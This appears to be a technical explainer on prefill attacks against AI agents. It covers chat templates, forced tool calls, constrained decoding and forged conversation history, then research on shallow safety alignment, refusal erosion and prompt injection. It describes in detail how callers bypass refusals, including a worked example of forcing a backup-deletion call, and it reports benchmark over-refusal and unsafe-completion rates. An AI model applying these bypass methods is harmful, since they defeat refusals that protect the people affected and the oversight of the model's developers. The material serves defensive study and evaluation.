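# Defending AI agents when an attacker writes the start of a response or tool call

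## How a model produces a tool call and which parts an attacker can fix

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that acts on what the model writes, such as a line requesting a file, a web search or a bank transfer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal usually comes in the first few words, as an apology or a statement that the model can't help. Some interfaces let the person who sends the request write those first words instead. The model then continues from that opening and often goes on to do the harmful task.

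Which defences work against this depends on how models generate text and on who controls each piece of the system around the model.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's family of models, gives a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens and a rule of thumb of three to four English characters per token. The word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software around the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, without revising earlier tokens.

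Chat models also "continue a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running models. An application sends a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, turns the list into a single sequence. It inserts control tokens, which represent structure rather than words, to mark where each turn starts and ends. These markers vary by model, and the guide shows two chat models that share a base model but use quite different ones.

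To get a reply, the template normally ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. The library also has a setting that removes the end marker from a final assistant message supplied by the caller, so the model continues that message instead of starting a new one. The caller's text is called a prefill. It has ordinary uses, such as starting a reply with a brace so that the model returns JSON. The library's ready-made pipeline uses this setting by default whenever the last message has the assistant role.

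### The formulas

Write x for the request and yₜ for the t-th token of the response. In ordinary generation the model's distribution for that token is

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so each token depends on the request and on the tokens the model has already produced. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, start from this formula and change one thing. The attacker chooses the first k tokens, which they write with a hat, and the first token the model generates freely is

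yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where the tilde means that yₖ₊₁ comes from the distribution on the right. P is the same function in both lines. Nothing in the sequence records who wrote which token, so the attacker's tokens enter the calculation exactly as the model's own would.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its per-token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to the token that would open a harmful answer and 99% to tokens that open a refusal. If an attacker prefills the harmful token, its factor in the product rises from 0.01 to 1, and the probability of the full answer then depends only on the later tokens. If safety training has mostly lowered the probabilities of the tokens that open harmful answers, which researchers call shallow alignment, little may prevent the model from completing the answer.

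*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses the same formulas but counts positions from the start of the whole conversation, including template markers. The marker for the assistant role is at position a, the first forced token is at a later position p, and the first free token is at p + k. The defence uses the fact that, at position a, the model has processed the request but none of the forced opening. The paper also distinguishes short openings from deep prefills, which are several sentences or longer.

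Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Whether this gives them a chance to notice an attacker's prefill depends on where the prefill goes. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model can't add reasoning there. A caller can also prefill the reasoning, which leaves the block open, and the model then continues the caller's reasoning.

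### A file deletion, token by token

A tool call is structured output in which a model names a function and its arguments for other software to run. The developer lists the available functions in the prompt, and the model calls one by writing tokens, just as it does when it writes prose. Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows the raw output for a question about the weather in Paris: an opening marker, a line of JSON with the function and the city, and a closing marker. Mistral AI's *Tool Calling* shows a conversation about two plus two as one unbroken string containing the tool list, the question, the calculator call, the result and the answer, in that order.

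Take an agent with one tool that lists files and one that deletes them, and a user who wants to destroy a company's only backup. In Qwen's layout the harmful call would look like this, with a control token on either side:

```
{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/srv/backups/november.tar"}}
```

Real tokenizers will differ in where they cut, but a plausible split gives 23 tokens:

```
 1 (marker: call opens)
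 2 {"      3 name       4 ":     5 "      6 delete    7 _file    8 ",
 9 "      10 arguments 11 ":    12 {"    13 path     14 ":
15 "/     16 srv       17 /     18 backups
19 /      20 november  21 .tar  22 "}}
23 (marker: call closes)
```

If the attacker fixes nothing, the model either opens a call or starts a sentence at position 1. That sentence might be a refusal or a question. It might also be a remark before a call, since Qwen's format allows other content in a message that contains a call. An attacker who controls the opening removes some of these options, and how many depends on where the fixed part ends.

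| Where the opening is fixed | Tokens fixed | What the model can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before any text | 1 | Which tool to call, and all its arguments. It can list files where the attacker hoped for a deletion, but it can't decline in words first. |
| After the tool name | 1 to 8 | The arguments. It can give an empty path, or one that doesn't exist. |
| Inside the first argument | 1 to 18 | The rest of the path, and any arguments after it. |

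The top two rows match settings that some APIs offer openly. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API forces a tool call by prefilling the assistant message, and the caller can require the model to call either some tool or one particular tool. The bottom row requires a prefill that extends into the tool call itself.

In that row, closing the path right after token 18, the earliest possible point, makes the call name the whole backup folder. Deleting that folder does more damage than deleting one archive. It is safer for the model to write something useless in place of the file name, or to abandon the JSON so that the call fails to parse. Constrained decoding, in which the software allows only tokens that fit a given grammar, prevents the model from abandoning the JSON.

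The order of the fields is only a convention, but it also affects what an attacker can fix. In Hugging Face's weather example, the arguments come before the function name, so an attacker who has fixed the path hasn't yet fixed the function, and the model could still list the folder. Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* instead puts the function name before the braces. A defender therefore has to check the particular model's template to know what a given prefill leaves open.

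### Who runs the tool

After token 23, the backup still exists because the model has only written a request. The executor is the software that receives a tool call and carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that most tool traffic goes to functions that the customer defines and runs, while Anthropic runs a few other tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application likewise executes the code for a function call. It matters who controls the executor because a check inside it constrains only people who can't edit it.

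**An API customer who also runs the tools** writes the messages, supplies the tool list and receives the finished call. This attacker can use any prefill the API accepts, though some APIs now accept none. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* says that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it. The customer also controls the executor for their own tools and can remove any check. They have little need for a model to delete a file they can already access, so the more worrying calls are those whose arguments are useful in themselves, such as working malicious code or a fraudulent message to someone else. The provider still controls what the API accepts, how it trains the model, any input and output filters, and the tools on its own servers.

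**A user of someone else's application** normally can't write in the assistant's turn at all. The user types into a box, the developer's code builds the message list, and an executor belonging to the developer or the model provider runs the call. Mistral AI describes its control tokens as ones that the user will never inject, so typing a marker's name should produce ordinary text. But if the application accepts a full conversation history from the user's browser and forwards it unchanged, the user can write assistant messages as freely as an API customer can.

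Even then, the developer controls the executor. For example, Anthropic's memory tool lets a model store notes in files, but the developer's code handles each file command, and the documentation requires that code to reject any path outside one folder. A similar rule would block the deletion of the backup no matter who wrote the 23 tokens.

**A person running an open-weight model**, whose parameters anyone can download, controls the template, the decoding software and the executor, so there is no API to reject a prefill. Struppek and colleagues point out that this person can also switch off outside filters, which leaves only the safeguards inside the model. People also edit the parameters to remove refusals, and Struppek and colleagues used one of these altered models to write most of their prefills. A model that resists prefills makes misuse harder for this attacker but can't rule it out.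 Only systems the attacker doesn't own, such as the mail server or bank that receives the call, can still impose a hard limit.

### How prompt injection differs

People easily confuse this attack with prompt injection, which is better known. In prompt injection, hostile text reaches the model as data, but the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter is the victim, and the candidate never uses the system.

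In the notation above, the CV is part of x, while a prefill fixes the output tokens ŷ₁ through ŷₖ. A hostile web page is also part of x, even when the agent fetches it halfway through a task, because templates put tool results outside the assistant's turn (Qwen's template formats them as special user messages). Both attacks exploit much the same weakness. David C argues that a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It also has no built-in distinction between its own words and a prefill.

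The defences against these two attacks overlap only partly. Marking untrusted documents as data, or training a model to rank instructions above data, doesn't protect against words already in the assistant's turn, and rejecting prefills doesn't stop instructions planted in a CV. David C's main recommendation, to constrain the system's actions with ordinary deterministic code outside the model, applies to both. Such code can block a harmful deletion whatever caused the model to generate the call, provided that the attacker doesn't control the executor.

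### Measuring attacks and refusals

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that a judge scores as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether a study counts attempts or requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that published rates generally count requests, and that some studies score a request as a success if any one of many tries worked. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One paper reported 89% for its own method on roughly that basis, using 392 tries, and compared it with 31% for a rival that had one scored output per request.

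Struppek and colleagues handle this more carefully. They try 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, which makes 115 attempts per request. They report the share of requests for which any attempt worked, and the share for which any variant of the best single kind worked. They also send each request 115 times with no prefill, to separate the effect of the prefill from the effect of repeated attempts.

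Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two systems each comply with exactly half of the harmful requests. A judge with 80% accuracy on both can still report 60% compliance for one and 46% for the other, because it overcounts compliance in the first and undercounts it in the second.

Tool calls can also mislead a judge that reads only text, because a model can write a refusal after the call has already gone out. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work over many turns, therefore bases its scores on what the tools did and what the scenario's policy allowed at that moment.

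The same benchmark also measures over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. The same refusal text counts as correct if the policy prohibits the action and as over-refusal if the policy permits it. Evaluating a defence requires both measurements, because an agent that never deletes anything will resist every attack on the backup but be useless for clearing disk space. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna had similar rates of unsafe completions, at 4% and 5%, but over-refusal rates of 17% and 9%. An agent that refuses often can still be unsafe. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both over-refusal (33%) and unsafe completions (58%) among the 13 models.

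## API features that let a caller write the start of an output

Several ordinary API features let an attacker write the opening of a reply. Developers mostly use these features to get output that a program can read. Each one controls a different part of the token sequence, though some share the same underlying mechanism.

### Prefill, prefix and partial modes

A caller prefills a reply by ending the message list with an unfinished assistant message, which the model continues. Anthropic illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, put to an older Claude model. The prefill is "The answer is (" and the request allows one token of output, so the developer gets only the letter of the answer.

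"Prefill" also has an older engineering meaning. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* that it usually refers to a speed-up in which the server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, regardless of who wrote it. In early 2025 they found six prominent models that let callers prefill a reply, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't allow this, and Anthropic has since dropped the feature from its newer models.

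Some other providers ask for a flag on the final assistant message. Mistral and DeepSeek use `"prefix": true`, while Moonshot AI and Alibaba use `"partial": true`.

Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases*, an undated guide with sample code for older models, has the widest range of examples. In one, a developer wants the model to play a pirate who always answers in French. A system prompt of several sentences doesn't do this reliably, but adding a short French opening to the response does. A three-word prefix can replace the system prompt, though the guide recommends using both because a prefix alone can produce noisy answers. The guide also presents prefixes as protection against jailbreaks. The developer puts a promise to answer with care after the user's message, so that the hostile message sits between two pieces of the developer's text. The guide adds that the same principle can get answers the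 model would normally refuse, so prefixes help whoever controls the assistant's turn.

DeepSeek (2024) introduced Chat Prefix Completion as a beta feature in July 2024. Companies that host DeepSeek's models can offer it too. For example, Huawei Cloud's documentation, updated in August 2026, shows a caller prefilling DeepSeek V3.2 with the first line of a Python sorting function, which the model then completes. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives developers one request format for many providers, documents the same flag for DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic in *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*. Because requests share one format, an application's code may not show which provider's rules apply to a prefill.

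Moonshot AI supports partial mode on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that reasons before it answers. One suggested use is a customer-service bot that opens every reply with the same greeting. Another is finishing an answer that hit its length limit, where the caller sends the unfinished text back for the model to continue. In thinking mode, the caller should also send back the earlier reasoning. An optional `name` field, meant for role play, also forms part of the prefix, so a check that reads only the message text would miss it. Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode* doesn't support models in thinking mode. Its main example is code completion, but it also covers image models, with an example that prefills the first line of a social media post about a coffee shop.

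Finishing a truncated answer is probably the hardest of these uses to distinguish from an attack, because the request has the same form whether the model wrote the unfinished text or the caller made it up. A provider could tell the two apart only by keeping a copy of the original output or signing it.

Providers also differ in whether they return the prefix. Moonshot AI and Alibaba return only the continuation, so the caller has to join the two parts. Mistral appears to return both, since its sample code removes the prefix from the start of the returned text. A safety filter that reads only the text Moonshot or Alibaba returns will miss the beginning of the answer, so it should read the prefix and the continuation together.

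### Why acceptance doesn't prove continuation

People who run open-weight models usually put them behind an inference server, which is a program that loads the model and answers requests. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documents one that copies OpenAI's request format. Two settings decide what it does with a final assistant message:

- `add_generation_prompt`, on by default, adds the marker for a new assistant turn.
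- `continue_final_message`, off by default, leaves the last message open so that the model continues it.

In vLLM, a caller can't enable `add_generation_prompt` and `continue_final_message` at the same time. With the default settings, vLLM can accept a final assistant message, close it, and have the model start another. Given the same list of messages, Hugging Face's pipeline has the model continue the final message.

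In the notation used earlier, continuation draws the first free token from P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ). If the server closes the message and opens a new one, that token comes from

P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, e, a)

where e is the marker that ends a message and a is the one that opens an assistant turn. The caller's text is still there and may still influence the model, but it's now history. The model has a fresh opening in which it can refuse.

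The same model can behave differently depending on who serves it. On the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a user reported that the official API continued a partial message but that the code published with the model didn't. That code treated the last assistant message as history and started a new, blank one.

If a tester sends a prefill, gets no error and sees a refusal, the model may have resisted the prefill or the server may never have applied it. An attack success rate from such a test is weak evidence about the model until someone has checked which happened. This is easy to check in vLLM, because the `return_prompt_text` setting returns the exact string that went into the model. On a closed API, a tester can end a harmless prefill in the middle of a word and see whether the reply supplies the missing letters. A handful of tries should usually settle it, but one isn't enough,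 because a model in a fresh turn might repeat or complete the fragment anyway.

Turning off continuation in vLLM's chat interface still leaves other ways for a caller to write the start of an output. The server also has a completions interface that takes a plain string as the prompt, which gives the caller far more control over the sequence. The chat interface has a field for a custom template, and an operator should check whether the server applies templates sent by callers. vLLM's API key doesn't protect every address. The documentation warns that `/invocations` gives access to the same models without a key, and recommends putting the server behind a reverse proxy.

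### Tool choice

When a request includes tools, the server also adds text to the model's input. Anthropic builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI puts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax its models were trained on. The tool names and descriptions that the caller writes therefore become part of the prompt.

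A separate setting, usually called `tool_choice`, controls whether the model may or must use the tools:

- `auto` leaves the decision to the model. It can call a tool, write text, or do both. This is Anthropic's default when a request lists tools.
- `none` prevents tool calls. In vLLM the definitions stay in the prompt by default even so.
- `any` requires a call but leaves the choice of tool open. OpenAI's name for this is `required`, which LiteLLM translates to `any` for Anthropic.
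- A named tool requires a call to that tool. The model still writes the arguments.

The last two force a tool call. Honest developers often do this just to get output in a fixed format. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* has an example with a tool called `record_summary`, whose only argument is text. Forcing the call guarantees that the summary arrives in a predictable field with no greeting before it, and no software has to run the tool afterwards.

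#### Anthropic forces a call by prefilling it

Anthropic's API forces a tool call by prefilling the assistant message, so the model writes no explanation before the call, even if the user explicitly asks for one. Every Claude model that accepts forced calls also skips its thinking when a call is forced.

In Anthropic's API, prefill and forced tool calls both start the model's turn with tokens it didn't choose, and the model continues from there. The caller can write any text in an ordinary prefill, but has much less freedom with a forced call, where they pick a setting and Anthropic's server supplies the text. In both cases, the supplied text fills the place where a refusal would usually go.

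A provider can ban prefills and still allow forced tool calls. Claude Fable 5 rejected prefills from callers but accepted forced tool calls, as Claude Opus 5 still does. Fable 5.1 and several later models reject forced calls too. For those models, Anthropic recommends the `auto` tool-choice setting with an instruction in the prompt to use the tool, so the model can think or object first.

### Constrained decoding

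vLLM takes another route to the same result. According to vLLM's guide to tool calling, the server forces calls by restricting which tokens the model can pick. The developer describes the permitted arguments in a schema, a formal description of the fields and the type of value each one takes. The server turns the schema into a small state machine that keeps track of where the output has got to. At each step it works out which tokens could legally come next and blocks the others. Building the machine can add several seconds to the first request, after which the server reuses it.

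Let A be the set of allowed tokens at some position, and P(v) the model's usual probability for token v. After blocking, the probability becomes

P(v) / Σ P(u), summed over every u in A

for tokens in A, and zero for all others. Suppose that, faced with the request to destroy the backup, the model gives 97% to tokens that begin a sentence and 3% to the token that opens a tool call. If the grammar allows only the second, its probability becomes 0.03 / 0.03, or 1. The model's strong preference for a sentence has no effect.

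When A contains a single token, constrained decoding is the same as prefilling that token. When A contains several, the model's probabilities still affect which one is chosen. Suppose the model gives 90% to listing files, 6% to deleting them and 4% to anything else. If the grammar allows only the two tools, listing gets about 94% and deletion about 6%, so the forced call will most likely be harmless. If the caller names the deletion tool, the model can no longer choose listing.

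Developers can also constrain the arguments of a tool call without forcing the model to make one. OpenAI has a `strict` setting that makes the arguments of a function call follow the schema, provided the schema stays within a supported subset. vLLM applies a similar constraint under `auto` when at least one tool sets `strict`. It constrains only the arguments of a call, so the model can still answer in text. Without `strict`, vLLM lets the model write freely under `auto` and extracts any calls from the raw text, so some will be malformed. Under `required` or a named tool, vLLM constrains the arguments whether or not `strict` is set.

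The benefit is that the output reliably has the right form. vLLM guarantees a call that software can parse, "not a high-quality one", and it doesn't guarantee a safe one either. A call to delete a company's only backup can still be valid, because the backup's path is a valid string.

The schema determines how much freedom the model keeps. The model could object in a free-text field, but not in a field with only two permitted values. Restricting the values can help a defender. If the deletion tool accepts only the names of three temporary folders, a call that follows the schema can't name the backup. But on an open API the caller writes the schema, and a field with one permitted value dictates that value just as a prefill would. A provider that screens prompts for harmful text should therefore screen schemas too.

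The same method works on plain replies. One vLLM example asks a model to classify the sentiment of a sentence and limits the answer to "positive" or "negative". This is convenient for sorting thousands of reviews, but it also prevents the model from declining, because neither permitted word is a refusal.

### Earlier turns and tool results

Many APIs keep no record of a conversation between requests, so the caller sends the whole history each time, including the model's earlier replies. Anthropic notes that developers can include synthetic replies that Claude didn't write. Moonshot AI has callers resend the model's replies and any tool results.

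The template closes each supplied turn and then opens a new one for the model, which chooses its own first words. Under `auto`, the model also decides whether to call a tool. The caller has fixed the model's evidence about what has happened so far. In the backup example, the caller could include an earlier tool call that listed the folder and a result indicating that a second copy exists elsewhere. The sequence would look the same even if no software had ever listed that folder.

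There are good reasons to let callers write parts of a conversation, including the model's turns. Developers write sample exchanges to show a model the style they want, and they shorten old conversations that no longer fit the model's input limit. Most tool results have to come from the caller because the caller's software runs most tools. In OpenAI's weather example, the application returns 25 degrees, and the model takes that as the temperature in Paris.

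Thinking blocks, the records of reasoning that some APIs return for the caller to send back, can be an exception. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a check on Claude Fable 5.1 for changes to anything before such a block. Anthropic's basic guide describes no comparable protection for ordinary assistant text.

An application developer can reduce the opportunity for this attack by keeping the conversation on their own server, so that a user's browser sends only the new message. OpenAI's sample code shows another option, in which a request refers to the previous response by an ID and adds only the tool's output. The application then doesn't have to resend the model's earlier words, but it still controls what the tool output contains.

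The table lists what each feature takes out of the model's hands.

| Feature | First words | Choice to act | Tool | Argument format | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, prefix or partial mode | Yes | Only if the text reaches into a call | Only if the text includes the name | Only the part already written | No |
| Final assistant message that the server closes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
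| `auto` | No | No | No | No | No |
| `none` | No | Yes, rules out a call | No tool available | No call to format | No |
| `any` or `required` | Yes, a call must come first | Yes | Only if the request lists one tool | Yes in vLLM | No |
| Named tool | Yes, a call must come first | Yes | Yes | Yes in vLLM | No |
| `strict` with `auto` | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Plain reply limited to set answers | Yes, to the permitted answers | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
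| Supplied earlier turns and tool results | No | No | No | No | Yes |

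## Why a fixed opening weakens refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term shallow alignment for safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Other groups had recently noticed that alignment training changes early tokens more than late ones, but Qi and colleagues linked this to prefills and several other attacks. Later studies of prefill generally build on their explanation.

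### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

Qi and colleagues tested two pairs of models, Meta's Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Google's Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. The first model in each pair is a base model, trained to predict text but not given safety training. The second is an aligned version, which its developer also trained to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the replies to 330 harmful requests, and all rates are shares of requests.

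The aligned models usually began their refusals with the same few words. The Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

The researchers then prefilled the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. The aligned models were about as safe with no prefill, with rates of 0% and 2.1%. Ordinary text contains plenty of refusals, so a base model can already continue one sensibly. Safety training could therefore get nearly all of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely, without changing how the model continues from them.

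To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected a full harmful answer to each request from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed both models in a pair the request and the first part of the answer, and compared the models' probabilities for the next token. They repeated this at each position in the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

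D = Σ P_aligned(v) · log( P_aligned(v) / P_base(v) ), summed over every token v

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose the only options are to go on with the harmful answer or to refuse. If the base model gives 70% to the harmful option at the first token and the aligned model gives it 1%, the divergence is about 1.14. If the figures twenty tokens later are 70% and 68%, it is about 0.001.

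In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

The prefill results are consistent with this explanation. The researchers gave the aligned Llama model the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let it continue. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first ten tokens accounted for most of the attack's success, and the next thirty added only 5.5 percentage points. Even after 40 tokens, the judge found no harmful content in 43% of the replies. Some of those may be failed attempts to comply, but the model still seems able to switch to refusing fairly often.

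The prefill experiments are causal evidence about behaviour, because the request and the model stay the same and only the opening changes. The KL comparison is descriptive. It shows where the two models differ, and it can't show by itself that this difference produces the refusals. A further experiment helps here. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the aligned Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues used the same examples but heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Protecting a handful of tokens was enough to preserve most of the refusals. (This could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. A person with the weights can simply leave the penalty out.)

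Shallow alignment also matters for providers that don't accept prefills. An attacker who can't write in the assistant's turn can search for odd strings to add to the request that make a compliant opening more likely. An attacker can also sample many replies under varied settings until one doesn't start with a refusal. On the same Llama model and the same requests, the first method succeeded 36.5% of the time and the second 54.9%. Removing the prefill feature blocks the easiest way to exploit this weakness but doesn't fix it in the model.

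### Why training changes the first tokens most

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training rarely shows a model the situation a prefill creates. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses, and people don't naturally write examples that give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for responses it wrote itself. Once it almost always opens its responses to harmful requests with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening and so is rarely penalized for continuing one.

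This can't be the whole explanation, because some training data does contain complete harmful answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For a harmful request, the rejected response is often the harmful answer, and the model sees every token of it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the model still learns so little from the later tokens.

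Their starting point is that language models tend to carry on in whatever direction the text has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of responses if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which

P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε

Once enough of a response is in place, the base model gives almost all the probability to a single token at each step, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer.

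A model learns little from tokens it already predicts. In supervised training, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if the base model gives it 2%, but only 0.01 for a word near the end that the model gives 99%. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version for supervised training and DPO. If the property holds, the contribution of tokens after t_c shrinks in proportion to √ε and stays small over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps. The probabilities of these later tokens therefore stay close to the base model's.

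The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each successive token. The probabilities rose steeply after the first few positions, as the theory requires, but exact-token probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. Lyu and colleagues reasonably reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would continue the same refusal, and they call the result a soft version of the property. But the theorem's bound involves √(2ε), which is 1 when ε is 0.5, too loose to show any suppression. The simpler 1 − p calculation still gives later tokens about half the push of the first one. So the account probably has the direction right, but it doesn't yet predict how shallow a given model will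 be. The probability measurements are also correlational, since they describe base models before any safety training.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) earlier traced the same imbalance to a different cause. Early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive corrections from many parts of the training objective, while the last tokens receive corrections only for themselves. Both causes could operate at once.

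Shallow alignment is not inevitable, because how deep refusal goes depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes shallow alignment as the known state of current models, but its own training moved most of the change out of the first few tokens and into a passage where the model assesses the request before deciding. Because training can affect the depth of refusal, developers now train models specifically to recover from harmful openings.

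Deeper alignment may not be enough either. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text further into a response can make a model abandon a refusal it has already begun. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers behind the original diagnosis, calls deep alignment necessary but not sufficient.

### Where a prefill takes hold

The studies so far look at probabilities and outputs. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) examined a network's hidden states while a prefill was working. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of a model computes at each token, and researchers can read or overwrite it in an open-weight model. Kwon used four small open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, SmolLM2 and Phi-3-mini.

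On the smallest Qwen model, a short prefill cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's hidden state at the last token of the request. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the harmful requests that the model fulfilled after a prefill scored 0.975 on average. The same set of harmful requests scored 0.966 without a prefill, when the model refused them, and harmless requests scored 0.055.

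Part of this result was certain in advance, as Kwon notes, because a prefill comes after the request and can't change a hidden state the model has already computed. But the experiment also shows that these models form a strong representation of harm before the prefill and then comply anyway.

Kwon intervened on the hidden states of the smallest Qwen model to find out where the refusal fails, and repeated the main tests on Phi-3-mini. This makes the evidence causal, at least for those two models.

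In one experiment, Kwon took the direction in the hidden states that the probe associates with harm and added it back while the model processed the prefill and wrote its next 18 tokens. Adding it over the whole stretch restored refusal for 41% of requests. Adding it over only the first half, about eleven tokens with four of them forced, restored 42%, while adding it over only the second half restored 6% even at double strength. Adding it at only the first position restored 9%. So the failure happens in a short window near the start that is wider than a single token.

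When Kwon replaced the entire hidden state at the start of the response with the average state from harmful requests, refusal came back every time. It also came back every time with a state taken from harmless requests. Any large disturbance at that point seems to stop the model from continuing the forced opening, so the 100% figure isn't evidence that information about harm restores refusal. A stricter test compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size. The harm direction restored refusal 48% of the time in the main run, against an average of 14% for the random directions.

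A second experiment used more of the model's internal state. Kwon averaged the hidden states from runs in which the model refused, subtracted the average from runs with a prefill, and added the difference during new attacks. This restored refusal for 74% of requests that were not used in the averaging, while a random change of the same size restored none. On Phi-3-mini, the averaged difference restored refusal for 69% of requests and the random change for 2%.

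The third experiment tested how the prefill continues to weaken refusal. Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. When Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%, and blocking attention to the prefill later in the response gave 4%.

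Kwon then ran the same test on the base version of the model, which has no trained refusal to restore. Blocking early attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% of responses to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. Since the prefill has a similar effect on models with no safety mechanism to switch off, it seems to work mostly through ordinary continuation of text, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account. Safety training does add to the effect of the block. When the block weakened the compliant continuation, the aligned model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

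Kwon identified where in the response this failure occurs but found no single layer or component responsible for it. Removing any one attention head, the smallest unit of the attention mechanism, did not reduce refusal of ordinary harmful requests. There may be no small "refusal part" for a developer to reinforce, although the study didn't test every kind of component.

The results are less clear-cut in larger models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still refused 24% of requests under the prefill, and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 15%. In the 7-billion-parameter aligned model, the attention block reduced harmful content but didn't cleanly restore worded refusals. These results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

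### Refusal fades while harm stays detectable

Yang and colleagues followed the hidden states through the prefill and into the text after it, using the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state in the middle of a network into the words it is pushing the model towards. They tracked a group of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unable", and a group of harm-related words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of 0 is the average for harmless conversations, and each point above that is one standard deviation.

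They ran 572 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all with the same short prefill, of which 383 succeeded. The average scores at one layer were:

| Signal and outcome | Start of prefill | End of prefill | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

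Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion. In successful attacks, the refusal signal fell by more than half during the prefill and came close to the harmless level once the model was writing freely. The harmfulness signal fell much less and stayed more than one standard deviation above the harmless average. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that the refusal signal reaches the harmless baseline by the end of the prefill, but that is slightly early, since the signal was still at 0.72 then and the baseline is zero.

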